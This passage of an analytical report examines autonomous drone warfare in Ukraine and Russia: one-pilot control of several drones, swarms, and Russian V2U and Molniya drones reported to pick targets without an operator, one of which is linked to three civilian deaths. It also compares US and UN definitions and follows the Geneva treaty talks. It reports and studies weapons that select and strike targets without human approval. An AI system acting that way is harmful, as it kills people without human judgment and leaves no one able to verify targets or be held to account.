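The clearest case of a staff shortage driving automation is the use of one operator to control several drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported in August that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has one operator control all five bomber drones in a raid to save manpower. According to Euromaidan Press, human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, so five may be close to the limit with present methods.

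Suppose each bomber needs a pilot and two people to load and maintain it. Five bombers with separate pilots would need 15 people, while five under one pilot would need 11. That is 80 percent fewer pilots but only 27 percent fewer people overall. One-to-many control therefore helps much more with a shortage of pilots than with a shortage of soldiers.

In a swarm, the drones also divide the work among themselves. Euromaidan Press reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had carried out more than a hundred missions using software from the company Swarmer that lets a group of drones decide which one strikes first and adjust if one fails. Six months earlier, CSIS had found only small experiments and no swarm whose drones communicated, made decisions and adapted together. Swarmer's missions took place in combat, but with far fewer drones than the hundreds that advocates of swarms have in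 mind. Sine.Engineering, another Ukrainian company, has a platform called Pasika for commanding a swarm, but its existence does not show that it has been used at the front.

Russia's most advertised drone swarm seems never to have flown in combat. From 2021, the manufacturer Kronshtadt promoted a large unmanned aircraft that would direct up to ten small drones. Bondar found no evidence that anyone had fielded it, and by August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt.

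The V2U, a cruder Russian fixed-wing attack drone, has progressed further. It flies in groups of up to seven, with distinctive markings painted on the wings. Bondar thinks the drones may use their cameras to recognise each other by these markings, which would need no radio signal that an enemy could jam, but admits this is an inference from how they behave.

### Strikes without an operator

The V2U is also the strongest case of a drone that picks its own targets. Drones that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, so an operator could have been involved. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other communication link. This shows that nobody steered them in flight, but not that they chose their own targets, since a simple cruise missile has no modem either. But the V2U also carries a powerful Nvidia computer and, reportedly, a trained image-recognition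 network. In May 2025, a group of seven reportedly left its planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. Bondar concluded that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

On July 6, 2026, a small winged drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), a Norwegian summary of a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian investigators believe that Russian troops had programmed the approximate location and that software was meant to choose the final target there. They found unencrypted images and code in unexploded drones, which showed that the software had been trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

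The investigators work for one side in the war, but their evidence is the drone itself and its computer, both of which the newspaper photographed. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua identified the drone as a Molniya. If that is right, at least some Molniyas can now do much more than follow an object an operator has picked.

There is less evidence for Ukrainian strikes of this kind. In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode", and human pilots flying other drones later found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* adds that the quadcopters had no video or other link and that Kokhanovskyy's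 company has not repeated the trial. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar and treats it as unconfirmed.

Even by Kokhanovskyy's account, ten drones hit about three targets, roughly the same rate as a skilled pilot, although some of the drones may have found nothing to attack.

More recent Ukrainian reports may describe drones that choose their own targets, but they are too vague to tell. According to LB.ua, the Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that its Bumblebee drones, made by Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can work with or without a pilot. Radio Svoboda's October headline quotes the phrase "found it, hit it, already without an operator". Both could also describe ordinary terminal guidance, in which a person chooses the target and the drone finishes the attack alone.

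Experts also disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons exist yet. In 2026, more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts told Euromaidan Press that they did not. At about the same time, Bondar judged that Russia had probably used one. The disagreement is partly about what counts. Walrus, the call sign of a Ukrainian drone developer interviewed by Euromaidan Press, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Another interviewee said the unsolved problem was making it reliable at scale. Even if a weapon can kill people without an operator, it may be too unreliable to replace many pilots.

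In spring 2025, when numbers were last reported, Russia was launching only 30 to 50 of its swarm drones a day in tests, according to the Institute for the Study of War, or about 900 to 1,500 a month. Ukraine alone used more than 200,000 drones of all kinds a month that year. In September, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years.

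## Official positions and legal arguments: what the shortage means for rules on autonomous weapons

### Which drones count as autonomous weapons

Most drones now in use are not autonomous weapons under the American definition, because a person still picks the target. A drone with terminal guidance is still semi-autonomous, a class that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) also calls "human in the loop". The US directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so fibre-optic drones probably fall outside it. US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior Pentagon officials must approve those that the directive covers before development and again before fielding.

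Diplomats at the United Nations use a slightly different definition from the American one. A Group of Governmental Experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The group's chair said its definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript from September 2026. The American directive, by contrast, defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage" targets an operator has selected (quoted in Sari, 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

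This difference could affect drones already at the front. Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told NPR that AI of the kind his company uses can navigate, fly to a target or "choose a target autonomously". A member of the company's test team said humans select the target. If a change of settings were enough to let the drone choose, it might count as autonomous under the definition used in the Geneva talks but semi-autonomous under US policy.

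| Type of drone | US directive | UN group's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Flown by hand, by radio or fibre | Probably not covered | Not autonomous |
| Terminal guidance onto a target the pilot picked | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, unless the software can also pick targets |
| Target recognition that needs a pilot's approval | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, unless it can attack without approval |
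| Several drones under one pilot who picks each target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, on the same condition |
| Swarm sent against a formation that an officer identified | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, on the same condition |
| Drone or swarm sent to find any tank in an area | Autonomous | Autonomous |

An army can ease a shortage of skilled pilots without using weapons that count as autonomous under the US directive. Even if software flew the whole route, the drone would still be semi-autonomous as long as a person picked the target on arrival.

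### One supervisor, many drones

A headcount shortage creates stronger pressure to let software choose targets, because human selection takes up a person's attention. Suppose software marks a possible target from 1 km away and the drone flies at 100 km/h. The supervisor has 36 seconds to approve or refuse the strike. If five drones find targets at the same moment, the supervisor has about seven seconds for each, and with ten drones, less than four. Commanders can avoid rushed approvals by staggering launches or having winged drones circle while they wait, but both slow the attack. A commander who wants more strikes from each supervisor will eventually be limited by the time approvals take, and letting the software choose would remove that limit.

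Before that point, approval may become a formality. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, called human-in-the-loop control "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Hoskins argues that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine, because correctly agreeing with it pleases everyone and correctly overruling it gains them nothing. This is a thought experiment, and an army that punished strikes on civilians or its own troops would give operators a reason to refuse. A more basic problem is that operators may be unable to check the target themselves. The soldier who told Radio Svoboda that AI marks targets a kilometre away added that the pilot may not see them, and a pilot who approves a square around something too small to make out is trusting the software.

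Jamming also pushes armies toward letting drones choose their own targets. If it covers the whole area where the targets are, nobody can approve a target that a radio-controlled drone discovers there. The army can use drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, send a drone to a fixed target that someone picked beforehand, or let the drone choose. The best evidence of drones that choose comes from Russia, which has more soldiers than Ukraine, and the V2U drones recovered in late 2025 had no communication link. Jamming could explain this at least as well as a shortage of people could, although Russia also has fewer drone personnel than its own target.

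### Ukrainian and Russian policy

When CSIS published its study in March 2025, Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon, and its military often called any unmanned system autonomous. People made the decisions to attack. However, CSIS described this practice as letting operators override the software, which gives them less control than requiring their approval. Under American definitions, that description could also fit an autonomous weapon with a human supervisor. CSIS expected people to keep control of attacks but thought they might move to higher-level supervision.

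By August 2026 Ukraine seems to have had a stricter rule. UNITED24 Media reported that Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons. Both statements can be true if the ministry's rules are internal instructions, but outsiders would then struggle to check whether units follow them. The ten quadcopters Ukraine reportedly sent out in "Terminator mode" in 2024 had no link to an operator, so they could not have met the requirement for human verification.

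President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned the UN General Assembly that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to NPR. NPR describes an arms race in which Ukrainian companies also take part.

Russia says existing law is sufficient and new binding rules are unnecessary. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted to hold consultations on autonomous weapons (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). According to AlgeriaTech, 166 countries voted in favour, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. If Bondar is right that the V2U selects its own targets, Russia has fielded a type of weapon that Ukraine's ministry reportedly forbids.

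### The argument from necessity

Supporters of battlefield autonomy argue that Ukraine has little choice. They say that because Russia invaded and has far more soldiers, Ukraine should be free to use weapons that spare its own troops, especially if Russia already has such weapons. Hoskins, despite dismissing human-in-the-loop control, expects any state whose existence is at risk to "use whatever means possible", and expects the law to clash with this to some extent. This prediction does not show that states are entitled to act this way.

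International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, binds the invaded state as well as the invader. Its rules already allow for military necessity, so a state cannot invoke necessity to set them aside. A narrower and more persuasive argument is that Ukraine should not accept limits beyond existing law while Russia rejects them.

Even then, Ukraine would have to show that drones that choose their own targets save soldiers whom other drones would not. Terminal guidance and one-to-many control already let fewer people do more, and both can leave the choice of target to a person. Letting the drone choose adds a benefit only in attacks that no person could have approved in time. The one public Ukrainian test is too little evidence of a decisive advantage. Ukraine would also bear much of the risk, because most of the fighting is on its territory and many of the civilians a drone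 might mistake for soldiers are Ukrainian.

### Civilians and surrendering soldiers

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. The risk applies to civilians and to wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers, all of whom the law protects.

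Surrender is a practical problem in this war. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who had seen only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until the moment of surrender. Such a soldier may be able to surrender only to a drone's camera. A pilot watching the video can understand raised hands, but software trained to find people would detect a person whether or not their hands were raised.

The ICRC would limit the objects that autonomous weapons can target to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These objects stay military, but a civilian bus that becomes a lawful target while it carries troops may be back in civilian use by the time a drone finds it.

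The share of flagged vehicles that are civilian depends on where the drone searches. Suppose its software flags 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. On a road where one vehicle in ten is military, 1,000 vehicles would produce 95 correct flags and 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. If 99 in 100 were military, the same software would produce about 940 correct flags per 1,000 vehicles and an average of 0.5 false ones. Limiting the search area can therefore protect civilians more than modestly improving the software would.

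Real error rates are much harder to find. Soldiers and developers have described software that mistook puddles for vehicles or could not tell a soldier from a civilian. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on its way to a petrol station, so the deaths do not show whether its software had misidentified anything. The success rates that CSIS collected don't establish an error rate either, and Jajcay's log counts hits on the intended target, whether or not the crew had chosen the right one.

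Human pilots also make mistakes, and defenders of automation say that software could make fewer. CSIS reports that target recognition reduces the effects of fatigue, stress and uneven skill, and can detect decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government argued that automating target identification and engagement can make strikes on military targets more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

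This reply does not distinguish between two kinds of error. A tired pilot who aims at a tank and hits a house has picked the right target but flown badly, and terminal guidance can correct that without choosing the target. A pilot who mistakes a farmer's truck for an army truck has picked the wrong target. Only the second kind of error is a reason to let software choose targets, and making that case would require comparing how often pilots and software pick the wrong target from the same video. Even if the software did better, a pilot could still check its choices when there was a working link and enough time.

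### Who must verify the target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding whether a type of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the particular object is of that type. An officer can decide before launch that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but Sari points out in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that this does not establish whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A drone that selects the target has to make that last check itself.

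The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgments and, when they activate a weapon, must be satisfied that every strike it could make will be lawful. Sari objects that nobody can complete the last legal check before the drone has found something. A strict ban on delegating legal judgments would therefore outlaw every autonomous weapon, which the ICRC does not propose. The objection is logically sound, but it matters less in practice if the weapon's use is tightly limited. An officer who sends a drone to look only for tanks, for ten minutes, in an area that civilians have left, can be fairly sure in advance that any strike it makes will be lawful.

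Sari describes three ways to handle the checks that remain after launch. The weapon can hand control back to a person, make the checks itself, or break off an attack that would require a judgment it cannot make. A jammed drone cannot hand back control, and Sari considers judgments about excessive civilian harm beyond current systems. Breaking off requires the drone to detect civilians, which cheap cameras and computers do poorly. These limits leave small autonomous drones suited only to areas with few or no civilians.

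Autonomy also makes accountability harder to establish. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' official draft from December 2025, keeps responsibility with states and individuals because nobody can transfer it to a machine. This answers the question of who is legally responsible, but investigators still need evidence of what happened. A pilot's video can provide some of that evidence, whereas a drone without a link sends back nothing and usually destroys its own computer.

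### The Geneva talks

In September 2026 the experts agreed on a final report. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with international law requires human judgment and control, and it includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and others had insisted on weakening the text, and the final version dropped references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. An investigator would need traceability after a strike without an operator. By the time the experts agreed on the report, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 CCW members, a majority of the membership.

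The CCW decides by consensus, so majority support is not enough. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that on November 21, 2026, its members agreed to start work on "an international instrument" over the next two years. They left open whether it would be binding. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), the text at about 2 a.m. still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the members had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold favours a treaty and calls the result a setback, because either Russia or the United States can veto any later move toward binding rules in the CCW.

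Most drones now in use would be lawful under any of the proposed rules if their crews obey existing law. The proposals don't cover terminal guidance onto a target that a pilot picked, unless the drone's software could also pick targets itself.

The December 2025 draft would restrict the types of target autonomous drones could attack, the area and duration of their use, and the number of attacks, though the final report has since changed parts of the draft. A drone that hunted tanks in a small area for a short time could comply, and the ICRC's additions would allow it too. The V2U's lack of a modem would not rule it out, because the draft allows a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism instead of a remote off switch. Its reported attack after detecting vehicles and civilians would be a more serious problem, since deliberate attacks on civilians are already illegal.

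The proposals differ most on drones that hunt soldiers. UNITED24 Media quoted Kokhanovskyy as saying of the Ukrainian test that "everything it sees will be killed". The ICRC would ban such a weapon everywhere. The draft might allow it in an area that held only enemy fighters, if none were wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC would also limit autonomous drones to objects that are military by nature, which would stop them from attacking ordinary trucks that an army uses for supplies, and petrol stations like the one in Zaporizhzhia. Infantry and supply trucks are common drone targets in this war, so both armies would give up more under the ICRC's rules than under the draft.
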